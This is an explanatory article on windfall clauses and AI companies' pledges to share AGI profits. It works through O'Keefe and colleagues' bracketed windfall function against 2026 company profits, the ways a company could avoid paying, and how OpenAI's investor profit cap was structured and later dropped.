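# Windfall clauses and corporate pledges to distribute AGI gains worldwide

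## What AI companies have promised to share, and how such promises differ

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company agrees to give away a set portion of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in artificial intelligence (AI) could produce them. The company makes this commitment before it has any serious prospect of earning such profits. This is the strictest form of a promise that AI companies have made more loosely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though companies define it differently. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

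The promises have become more specific as the companies have grown richer. But Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported for the Associated Press that the companies had not yet decided how their schemes would work, how much they would disclose, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

### Why the profits might be vast, and why taxes might not spread them

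*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, makes the fullest economic case for a pledge. It argues that most past machines made workers more productive, and wages rose. But if AI can do nearly every task itself, firms can buy machine work instead of human work, and money that once went to employees would go to the machines' owners. Because ownership of capital is already concentrated, inequality would grow.

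O'Keefe and colleagues thought the proceeds might go to one firm or a handful that supplied the whole world, for two reasons. Serving one more customer with a digital product costs little, which favours the largest seller. A system that can apply what it learned in one field to another also gives an edge to companies working in many fields. But they noted that economists disagree, and that if machine skills transferred badly between fields, each industry might have its own monopoly instead. The general-purpose models now on sale give less reason to expect poor transfer. It is still unclear whether competition will hold down prices and profits.

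The report defines a windfall as annual profits of about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. One percent of GWP is currently a little over a trillion dollars. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP that year. The report describes a windfall as unlikely but not implausible.

If governments taxed AI companies' gains, most of the revenue would go to each company's host state, the country whose law and government control it. Host states would spend that money mostly on their own citizens. Other countries would have to find some way to tax a foreign firm, and many could not. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), a study of what companies mean by "democratising" the technology, quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying it would be a failure if most of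 the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States".

Poorer countries have the most at stake. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that new technologies favour skills over cheap labour, and that global supply chains make it harder for poor countries to use workers where richer ones use machines. Software written abroad could close off a country's usual route out of poverty, and the country would have no claim on the company that sells it.

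None of this makes a private contract better than a tax. The report concedes that taxes have more democratic legitimacy, that companies might comply with them more reliably, and that a contract cannot override a tax. It argues for a contract based on what can happen soon. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the short conference paper that preceded the report, points out that a campaigner for the clause has to persuade individual firms, whereas tax reform needs a political majority. A tax that paid out across borders would be even harder to pass, because it would need majorities in favour of sending the money abroad.

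### From a passage in a book to a draft contract

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a firm could honour this principle and still make money by adopting a windfall clause. Shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to all of humanity, for instance in equal shares.

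Bostrom expected firms to find such a pledge cheap, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling, and managers and investors do not plan around such remote chances. He thought states could make a similar deal, in which a country whose output passed some huge fraction of the world's, perhaps 90%, would share the excess. Voluntary pledges would come first and laws and treaties later, and someone would eventually have to turn the vague principle into requirements that outsiders could verify.

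The argument that signing a windfall clause costs almost nothing holds only while a windfall looks remote, so it is weakest for the firms whose signatures would matter most.

Three years later, the principle gained a large public following through the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers in California and have since drawn more than 5,700 signatures. Under Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", the wealth AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23 repeats Bostrom's phrase about widely shared ethical ideals. Signatories endorse these outcomes, but neither principle requires anyone to pay for them.

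In its 2018 Charter, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all", and adds that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. The wording is ambitious, but it concerns how people use AGI, and it doesn't specify a sum, a date or any recipient narrower than everybody.

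The wording of OpenAI's aims has also changed over time. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the mission statements in the company's tax filings, found that the 2016 version included the aim of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The current mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not include the word "evenly", and it could be fulfilled while a few people benefit far more than everyone else.

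In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues added contract terms to Bostrom's idea. A company would sign early and owe nothing unless its profits became enormous. It would then pay a share that rises with those profits, whereas Bostrom had imagined handing over everything above a ceiling. They wanted companies to sign early partly because people can bargain more calmly before anyone is fabulously rich, and because a firm that already has the money can spend some of it fighting a new obligation. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe, the lead author, gave an OpenAI address for correspondence, so at least one likely signatory knew the proposal well.

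### The parties, and the companies behind the promises

In the 2020 design, the signatory is the company that agrees to pay. The distributor receives the money and passes it on, and it can sue because it is the other party to the contract. The beneficiaries are the people who are supposed to gain. They don't sign the contract, and they depend on the distributor to press their claim unless someone gives them a right to go to court. The host state isn't a party to the contract, but its courts may have to interpret it, and its government can tax the profits or even seize the company.

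Real arrangements are messier, and OpenAI's is the leading example. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation without owners that must use its assets for a stated purpose. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors. It reorganised in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the operating company at the time of the change, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. Special voting rights let the Foundation appoint and replace the company's directors despite its minority stake.

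The Foundation is something like both a distributor and a controlling shareholder. Under the 2025 plan, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to step back to observer status within a year. Because most of them help run the company, the Foundation's directors seem unlikely to sue it.

The operating company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic is. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It can pay dividends and sell shares like any other company. It doesn't have to give away any set amount, and it can pursue its purpose without giving away any money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that most of the company's work for its mission happens inside the business, through safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, and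 that these activities also have commercial value.

### How firmly a promise binds

Promises to share AI gains fall into a rough order, from the easiest to abandon to the hardest:

1. A statement of purpose: OpenAI's 2018 Charter.
2. A voluntary programme: Anthropic's discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions.
3. A contract: the Windfall Clause proposed in 2020.
4. A term in the ownership structure: the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.
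5. A transfer already made: the 26% of OpenAI that the Foundation received in 2025.

A company can rewrite a statement of purpose whenever it likes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledges this about his own company. He lists "universal prosperity" among its principles and promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, which commits OpenAI to giving notice of changes but not to avoiding them. A voluntary programme lasts only as long as its budget. If a company breaks a contract, however, the other party acquires a legal claim.

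Even the strongest promises are less secure than they look. A promise written into a company's ownership structure takes effect without a further decision to give, but whoever can amend the structure can also change the promise. OpenAI, for example, once capped what its investors could earn but no longer does. A company can't reverse a completed transfer of shares to a foundation, but the transfer alone doesn't get their value to the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the OpenAI Foundation committed $1 billion to grantmaking in 2026, which is less than 1% of what its stake was worth the year before.

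A single scheme can also combine firmer and weaker kinds of promise. Anthropic's fund uses shares, as the firmest promises do, but Anthropic wholly owns the company that serves as the fund, and the plan still needed stockholders' approval when it was announced. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the move reflected an intention to act later more than an action now.

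Some announcements are public policy proposals, not pledges. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people. OpenAI did not pledge any of its own shares as part of the proposal.

### Revenue, profit, company value and benefit to users

A pledge to give away 5% is hard to evaluate unless it specifies 5% of what. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, for example, the possible bases differed widely, so the amount pledged would depend heavily on which one was used.

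Anthropic's revenue, the money its customers pay, was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*), and $17 billion in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made its first operating profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, in the second quarter, but returned to an operating loss in the third. A company's value is the price of all its shares together, which reflects what investors expect it to earn in future. About two weeks after the loss became public, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

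Within one month, a pledge of 5% of quarterly revenue would have yielded $850 million, a pledge of 5% of quarterly operating profit would have yielded nothing, and 5% of the shares would have been worth $75 billion on paper. The windfall threshold was still far off. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate come to $68 billion, which would be well under a tenth of 1% of GWP even if all of it were profit. Profits may also stay low for legitimate reasons. Williams notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to buying computing power, and a company that spends its income on growth can become very valuable long before it owes anything under a profit-based pledge.

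None of these figures include the benefit to users, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. Seger and colleagues distinguish wider use of AI from wider distribution of its profits, but company statements often conflate the two. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and say that everyone should have a chance at a meaningful share of the prosperity. Access could be worth more to many people than any payment. But a company can widen access by selling more subscriptions, and someone who has lost a salary to automation still needs an income. In his principles, Altman looks to governments to address lost income, and says they may need to consider new economic models.

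People can also benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that could also be used to find poisons. Even if only a few licensed users could run it, the medicines could still go to everyone who needed them.

### What a pledge has to settle

Anyone writing or judging a pledge needs to know how much the company owes and what that amount is measured against. They also need to know whether the company will provide cash, shares, or access to its products, or limit its investors' returns. The other questions are who receives the benefit and who chooses them, who can sue the company if it fails to deliver, and who can change the terms later and with whose consent.

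Bostrom's sketch specified the amount (everything above a trillion dollars a year), the form (money) and the recipients (all of humanity). On enforcement and amendment, he offered only the proviso that the guarantee was worth something insofar as people could trust the commitment. OpenAI's Charter names only the recipients, which it defines as everyone. The share pledges of 2025 and 2026 put numbers on the amount but left the choice of recipients largely to the companies and the bodies they set up.

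## Setting the profit level that triggers payment and the amount owed

The 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues sets the amount a company owes with a formula called the windfall function. Like an income tax, it divides a company's annual profits into brackets and charges a higher rate in each successive one. The brackets are fractions of gross world product (GWP), so they grow with the world economy. Profits here mean income before tax, added up across the company and its subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the brackets and rates as an illustration and thought the best version might look quite different.

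### How the formula works

Let p be a company's annual profits and W(p) the amount it owes, both as percentages of GWP.

| Profits, p (% of GWP) | Rate inside the bracket | Amount owed, W(p) (% of GWP) | Share of total profits owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (p − 0.1) | 0.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) | 18.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) | 46.8% |

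Each rate applies only to the profits inside its own bracket. A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), then 20% of the last 1% (0.2% of GWP). It owes 0.209% of GWP in all, which is about 10% of its profits.

In the second worked example, an AI company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion by an OECD projection (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, again a little under 10% of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues picked $5 trillion for ease of arithmetic and did not claim it was likely. They picked 2060 because AI researchers surveyed in the late 2010s gave 2061 as their median date for machines outperforming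 people at every economically relevant task.

### What the formula has to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues judge the function by six criteria: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness.

Transparency means that outsiders can easily work out what a company owes and whether it has paid. This avoids disputes, and courts are more willing to enforce definite terms. The payments work like tax brackets, which most people already understand, but the contract also has to name whose estimate of GWP counts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a body such as the World Bank. How GWP is estimated matters as much as who estimates it. GWP is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, but more than $200 trillion when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Using the adjusted figure would raise the first threshold from about $120 billion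 of profit to more than $200 billion.

The profit threshold is set as a share of GWP so that it grows with the world economy. Bostrom's ceiling of a trillion dollars a year was 1.2% of GWP in 2018. It is about 0.8% now and would be less than 0.4% in the example's $268 trillion economy, so a fixed dollar threshold would apply to increasingly ordinary companies.

An adequate payment is in proportion to the problems it is meant to address. The $488 billion in the example is more than Americans gave to all charities in 2018. But split equally among the ten billion or so people likely to be alive in 2060, it comes to about $49 each for the year. The total could pay for very large health or education programmes, but $49 would not replace anyone's wages.

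The 1% bracket is meant to commit companies before they earn a windfall. A company approaching a windfall makes small payments first, which gets it used to paying and gives a court evidence that it meant to be bound. The distributor also has to set up its procedures while the sums are small and people have less reason to fight over how they are distributed.

Incentive alignment requires that a company always be better off earning more. The function meets this requirement because the amount owed rises smoothly and the top rate is 50%. Even a company that also paid the 21% US federal corporate tax, with no deduction for its windfall payments, would keep 29 cents of each extra dollar. But the function treats each year separately, which gives managers a reason to shift profits between years. A company that earns 1% of GWP two years running owes 0.018% of GWP in total. If it earns 0.5% in one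 year and 1.5% in the next, it owes 0.113%, about six times as much on the same profits. Averaging profits over several years would remove most of this incentive.

The last criterion, competitiveness, conflicts with adequacy. A signatory has to keep enough money to invest and to compete with companies that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company earning more than 1% of GWP can afford what is in effect a second layer of corporate tax. They accept that the payments might still reduce investment, as studies of ordinary corporate taxes have found, though economists dispute by how much.

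### Which companies would owe money in 2026

When O'Keefe and colleagues checked the brackets against 2018 profits, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had passed the first threshold. It earned about $111 billion, or 0.13% of a GWP of $85.8 trillion. AI has since raised other companies' profits above that threshold. With GWP at $120 trillion, a company starts to owe money when its profit reaches $120 billion, and the 20% rate starts at $1.2 trillion.

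NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, is the clearest case. Its *Form 8-K* (2026) shows pre-tax income of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported another $141.4 billion for the following half-year, up from $53.1 billion a year earlier. Together, the filings imply pre-tax income of $229.7 billion for the four quarters to July.

Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $331.8 billion for the year to June, and its income statement shows pre-tax profit of $165.9 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives third-quarter operating income of $40.6 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies. Subtracting the loss from operating income and multiplying by four gives a rough annual rate of $128 billion in pre-tax profit.

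| Company | Period | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Four quarters to July 2026 | $229.7 billion | 0.19% | $1.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | $165.9 billion | 0.14% | $460 million |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026, times four | About $128 billion | 0.11% | About $80 million |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss | None | Nothing |

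Microsoft would owe something at any gross world product (GWP) below $165.9 trillion, so the result doesn't depend on the exact estimate. The comparison with 2018 is slightly unfair because the Aramco figure was for profit after tax. But NVIDIA's after-tax profit of $192.9 billion and Microsoft's of $133.7 billion also exceed $120 billion.

The AI labs would owe nothing. Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion, so it would have stayed far below the threshold even with no costs. OpenAI would need to earn more than $120 billion before tax to owe anything, and in the year to June 2025 its losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.6 billion. A clause that only the labs had signed would therefore have missed the largest AI profits of 2026, which went to the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

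The sums are also modest. NVIDIA's $1.1 billion is about 0.5% of its profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. Unless the contract rules out counting existing donations, a company in the second bracket might not have to give more than it does today.

Some of these profits are paper gains. NVIDIA's figure includes about $30.6 billion of gains on shares it holds. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in a single quarter. Alphabet went from a $10.7 billion gain on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2025 to an $8.7 billion loss a year later. A rise in one AI company's valuation can therefore increase another company's windfall payment, even if nobody has sold any shares. A contract could instead use operating income, which excludes investment gains and losses. On that basis,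 Alphabet's annual rate would be $162 billion and it would owe about $420 million, five times the amount in the table.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company was unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third, so it would have years of practice with small payments. NVIDIA's pre-tax profit was $84 billion in the year to January 2025 and nearly three times that eighteen months later. It would have to grow another fivefold to reach the 20% rate, which would take less than three years at the same pace, though companies seldom keep up such growth. Profits have kept rising since. With the results NVIDIA published in November, its operating income over four quarters comes to $239 billion.

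The top bracket has also become a little easier to reach. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company reaching it, because even at a 20% profit margin, which they called unusually high, a company would need revenue equal to half of GWP. NVIDIA's operating margin was 67% in the quarter to October. A company with that margin would need revenue equal to 15% of GWP.

### What it costs a company to sign

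A company that signs a windfall clause today commits to a payment it will probably never have to make. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost of that commitment by multiplying the size of the payment by the chance of it falling due, then discounting the result because payment lies far in the future. This expected cost also affects whether directors may lawfully sign.

"The Windfall Clause" assumes that the company owes the $488.12 billion from the second worked example every year forever, starting in 2060. It discounts future payments at 10% a year, roughly the return that internet software companies have to offer investors, which gives a 2019 value of $64.9 billion. It then supposes, "optimistically", that the company has a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, which lowers the expected cost to $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor in the report's comparison, the drug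 company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in 2015, also in 2010 dollars.

There is a slip in the discounting. The calculation multiplies by 0.9 for every year of waiting. But a dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1 divided by 1.1, or about 0.909, today. The difference is small for one year and large over 41. Done correctly, the sum is:

expected cost = 1% × $488.12 billion × (1/1.1^41 + 1/1.1^42 + 1/1.1^43 + ...) = $1.08 billion

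That is 2.6 times Gilead's donations, compared with O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of about 1.6 times, but a large technology company could still afford it. The result is much more sensitive to the guessed probability and date.

| Years until payments start | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion | $53.9 billion |
| 20 | $8.0 billion | $79.8 billion | $399 billion |
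| 10 | $20.7 billion | $207 billion | $1,035 billion |

Every row uses the same annual payment, which assumes a world economy much larger than today's, so the ten-year figures are probably too high. Even so, a company that sees a one in ten chance of a windfall within twenty years is being asked for about $80 billion, which its directors could hardly treat as a normal charitable budget.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variant in which companies that are more likely to earn a windfall would promise less. If one company is ten times as likely as another to owe payment, it could promise a tenth as much, and signing would cost both the same in expectation. This might persuade the leading labs to sign, but they are the most likely to owe anything, and they would get the lightest terms.

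O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise can cost the company little and still be valuable to everyone else. Some of the value comes without any payment, they say, because people may worry less about AI if they know they would share in the gains. They add that shareholders discount distant costs heavily, while a lasting concentration of wealth and power does the same damage whenever it starts. The argument is fair for the social benefits but weaker for the money itself, because a payment with a 1% chance of arriving in forty years is worth no more to a poor household than the little it costs the company.

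### Why profits might never reach the threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause might never take effect. They say it is meant for extreme cases, and that other policies would have to deal with the harm AI does in less extreme ones. But AI could transform the economy and still leave every signatory's profits below 1% of gross world product.

Spending on growth can lower reported profit, though how far depends on what a company buys. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026 and still reported $165.9 billion of profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. Researchers' salaries and rented computing power count as costs straight away. A lab that rents its computers and puts every dollar into the next model can therefore report losses for as long as investors will fund it.

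Competition can also pass the gains to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI followed that pattern, it would have to create value worth about 45% of GWP a year for all AI innovators together to earn 1% of GWP. Nordhaus's figure is an average over a mostly competitive economy, and a company with no close rival could keep far more, as NVIDIA's margins suggest. If competition holds prices down, companies will owe little under the clause, but users will already be getting much of the benefit.

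The profits might instead be enormous in total but divided among several companies. If five signatories each earned 0.9% of GWP, each would owe 0.008% of GWP, and together they would pay 0.04%, or about $48 billion at today's GWP. One company earning the same 4.5% of GWP would owe 0.709%, or about $850 billion. The formula therefore collects far more from a monopoly than from an oligopoly with the same total profits, even though O'Keefe and colleagues considered both outcomes possible. A contract that several companies signed together could set the rate by their combined profits, though each would then owe more whenever a competitor did well.

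Finally, shareholders can become very rich before a company has any profits to share. By the time Anthropic went public, its early investors and employees had made gains that a profit-based clause would not cover.

### Market value or revenue as the trigger

O'Keefe and colleagues call a formula based on market value "especially promising". Managers can shrink reported profits with accounting choices, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Market value also rises when investors expect large profits, so payments could begin years earlier than under a formula based on profits.

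However, the brackets would need new numbers. NVIDIA was worth $4.76 trillion in February 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has another earnings blowout for Q4 with revenues of $68.1B*, or about 34 times its pre-tax profit for the year. That is 4% of GWP, which would put the company well inside the 20% bracket, although its profits had barely reached the 1% bracket. If the formula were applied unchanged to Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, the company would owe about $71 billion a year, though it had taken in $33 billion in nine months.

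O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company could owe money under this version in a year with no profits. An annual charge would also keep taking from the same wealth even if the share price never moved, because market value, unlike profit, mostly carries over from one year to the next. A contract could avoid this by charging only when market value passes its previous peak, and could let the company pay in shares to preserve its cash. Companies that haven't gone public would need another way to price their shares.

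Revenue is harder to disguise than profit because it doesn't depend on which costs are deducted, but it is a poor guide to what a company can afford. A payment of 1% of revenue would take about 1.3% of NVIDIA's pre-tax profits and 2% of Microsoft's. Anthropic would have owed $170 million for its third quarter despite running a loss. A company that cut its prices sharply to serve more people would give up a larger share of its profits than one that charged as much as it could. Revenue also gets counted more than once, because a lab uses its customers' payments to pay a cloud company, which spends part of that money on chips.

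For a young, fast-growing company, basing the obligation on market value and paying it in shares looks the most workable of the three options, because it gives the public something without using up the cash the company needs to operate. The drawback is that the amount depends on the stock market, which can badly misprice a new technology. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention capping what each share may earn, as OpenAI did in 2019.

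### How a company could avoid paying

In their shorter 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish loopholes, which better drafting can narrow, from outright refusal to pay, which they doubt the clause alone could solve. The 2020 report discusses three loopholes.

A signatory could book its profits in a parent, subsidiary or sister company that never signed, much as multinationals do to avoid tax. The proposed remedy is to bind the parent company and count the worldwide profits of every company it controls. Under accounting rules, a parent's income statement already includes the companies it majority-owns. Shifting profits to cheat the distributor might also violate fraudulent-transfer law or a company's duty to carry out its contracts in good faith.

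This works less well for partial ownership. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, too little to bring all of OpenAI's profits into its accounts. If Microsoft had signed and OpenAI had not, the clause would miss most of a windfall at OpenAI. A complete split is even harder to cover. A company could give its shareholders stock in a new, independent business, and each company's profits would be counted separately from the bottom bracket. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind any business that separates from the signatory and keep adding their profits together.

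The second loophole is to pay the money to shareholders before the distributor can collect it. Dividends don't change the amount owed, since the formula uses profits before dividends, but they could leave too little cash to pay it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this would be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only from its surplus, meaning what is left after its debts, and a binding windfall obligation is a debt. This protection doesn't apply if the pledge isn't legally binding when the money falls due.

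The third is to sell the profitable AI system to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with AI assets worth X trillion dollars, whose shareholders would keep a third of that after windfall payments. Selling for less than X trillion would leave the shareholders worse off, because the sale price counts as profit and the company owes a share of it under the clause. Directors should therefore refuse any lower offer, and at the full price the distributor does at least as well as it would have without the sale.

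The brackets make this answer stronger than O'Keefe and colleagues claimed. A company with profits of 1% of GWP a year owes 0.009% of GWP each year. If it sold the business for ten years' worth of profits, and the whole price counted as profit, it would earn 10% of GWP in one year and owe 1.809%, about twenty times what it would have owed over the ten years.

The weak point is the assumption that directors want a high price. If the same people own the buyer and the seller, a low price costs the owners nothing and only the distributor loses money. An independent valuation of any large sale would help. Starting early would also help, because a company could sell a promising system while it still looked nearly worthless.

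O'Keefe and colleagues expected that other loopholes remained, and pay is an obvious candidate. Salaries, bonuses and share awards are deducted from profits before the formula applies. Microsoft recorded $12.4 billion of share-based pay as a cost in the year to June 2026. Founders who also run their company could take a large part of a windfall as compensation. To prevent this, the contract would have to add very large pay packages back into profits.

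## How a cap on investors' returns worked at OpenAI, and why it was dropped

A profit cap sets the most that each investor may ever receive and leaves the rest to a nonprofit, whereas a windfall function charges a company a share of its profits. OpenAI had a profit cap from March 2019 until October 2025 but never made enough profit to reach it.

### The terms of 2019

When OpenAI (2019) announced the cap, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while keeping its mission first. So it set up its new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, as a limited partnership. Investors and employees became limited partners, who did not run the business but shared in its profits, up to a cap each had agreed to in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected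 to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $1 billion on first-round terms, for example, could receive up to $100 billion from the partnership. If the investor's share of the profits came to $130 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $30 billion. If it came to $60 billion, the investor would keep all of it.

The actual first round was much smaller, at more than $100 million according to OpenAI (2024), which implies a combined cap on returns of more than $10 billion. Even so, TechCrunch reported at the time that some people feared the new structure would make OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups.

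Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. But OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", so it had left itself room from the start to change the structure.

The often-cited cap of 100 times an investor's investment applied only to the first round. As a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, points out, OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor, and by 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as "single digits now".

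### Microsoft's ceiling and the order of payment

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), this investment was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose its cap. The terms became public years later through OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers list the cap on each of Microsoft's investments.

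| Year | Invested | Multiple | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | About 7 | $92 billion |

Musk's lawyers had an interest in making the deal look generous, but their figures add up to the same total that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from Microsoft's own planning documents.

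The fullest account of who would be paid when comes from Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, who saw documents on the 2023 deal. OpenAI would distribute its profits in this order:

1. The first investors recover the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion, which requires about $17 billion of profit.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49% until it has earned $92 billion. Other investors and employees take another 49% until they have earned about $150 billion.
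4. As investors reach their ceilings, their shares revert to the nonprofit.

With a 49% share, Microsoft would reach $92 billion only after OpenAI earned another $188 billion. Kahn treats the $92 billion as profit on top of the $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion, but the individual ceilings suggest that $92 billion may have been the total. It is also unclear whether the nonprofit would have gained as soon as Microsoft reached its ceiling or only after everyone else had too.

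The nonprofit would have received very little until OpenAI had paid out $275 billion, the amount needed for everyone to reach their targets. The nonprofit's own target was 100 times its investment, the same multiple the first investors had. But the 2023 agreement counted its intellectual property as an investment of only $60.8 million, so its target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2% of the total. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports these figures from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk in court.

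Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, estimated that OpenAI would take about a decade to pay off Microsoft, even if it earned $350 million in 2024 and doubled its profit every year after that. He called these assumptions hugely optimistic.

### The company value at which the public gains

How much a company must be worth before an investor reaches a return cap depends on the price the investor paid as well as the cap's multiple. If investors share profits in proportion to their stakes, an investor with a 100x cap reaches it when the company is worth 100 times its value at the time of the investment. For example, someone who pays $1 billion for 20% of a company values it at $5 billion, and that stake reaches the $100 billion cap when the company is worth $500 billion. If later share sales cut the stake to 10%, the company has to be worth $1 trillion.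 A lower multiple can therefore set an equally high threshold if the investor paid a higher price.

OpenAI divided its profits by negotiated percentages instead, so the $275 billion it owed to everyone under the 2023 terms is a better guide to what the nonprofit would have received. If OpenAI had paid out that amount over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion. If it had paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $731 billion. These figures assume that the caps stayed at their 2023 levels and that OpenAI took no more investors.

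The public could not have done this calculation at the time because, according to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI agreed to Microsoft's request to leave the 20-fold ceiling out of its 2019 announcement. In a July 2019 email found by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

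### A ceiling that rose by 20% a year

In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge the change, but evidence from the Musk trial in May 2026 supports the reports, at least for Microsoft. The $92 billion figure came from a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board in January 2023. A footnote gave the 20% annual increase, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures on the witness stand, according to GeekWire. Luciano-Adams adds that the target would also have risen with inflation. Schizer's testimony implies that other investors had similar increases.

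A fixed cap loses value the longer investors wait for their money, so they had reason to ask for some increase. But a cap that grows 20% a year doubles in less than four years, and is 6.2 times as high after ten years and 38 times as high after twenty.

| Ceiling | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion invested at 100x | $100 billion | $619 billion | $3.8 trillion |
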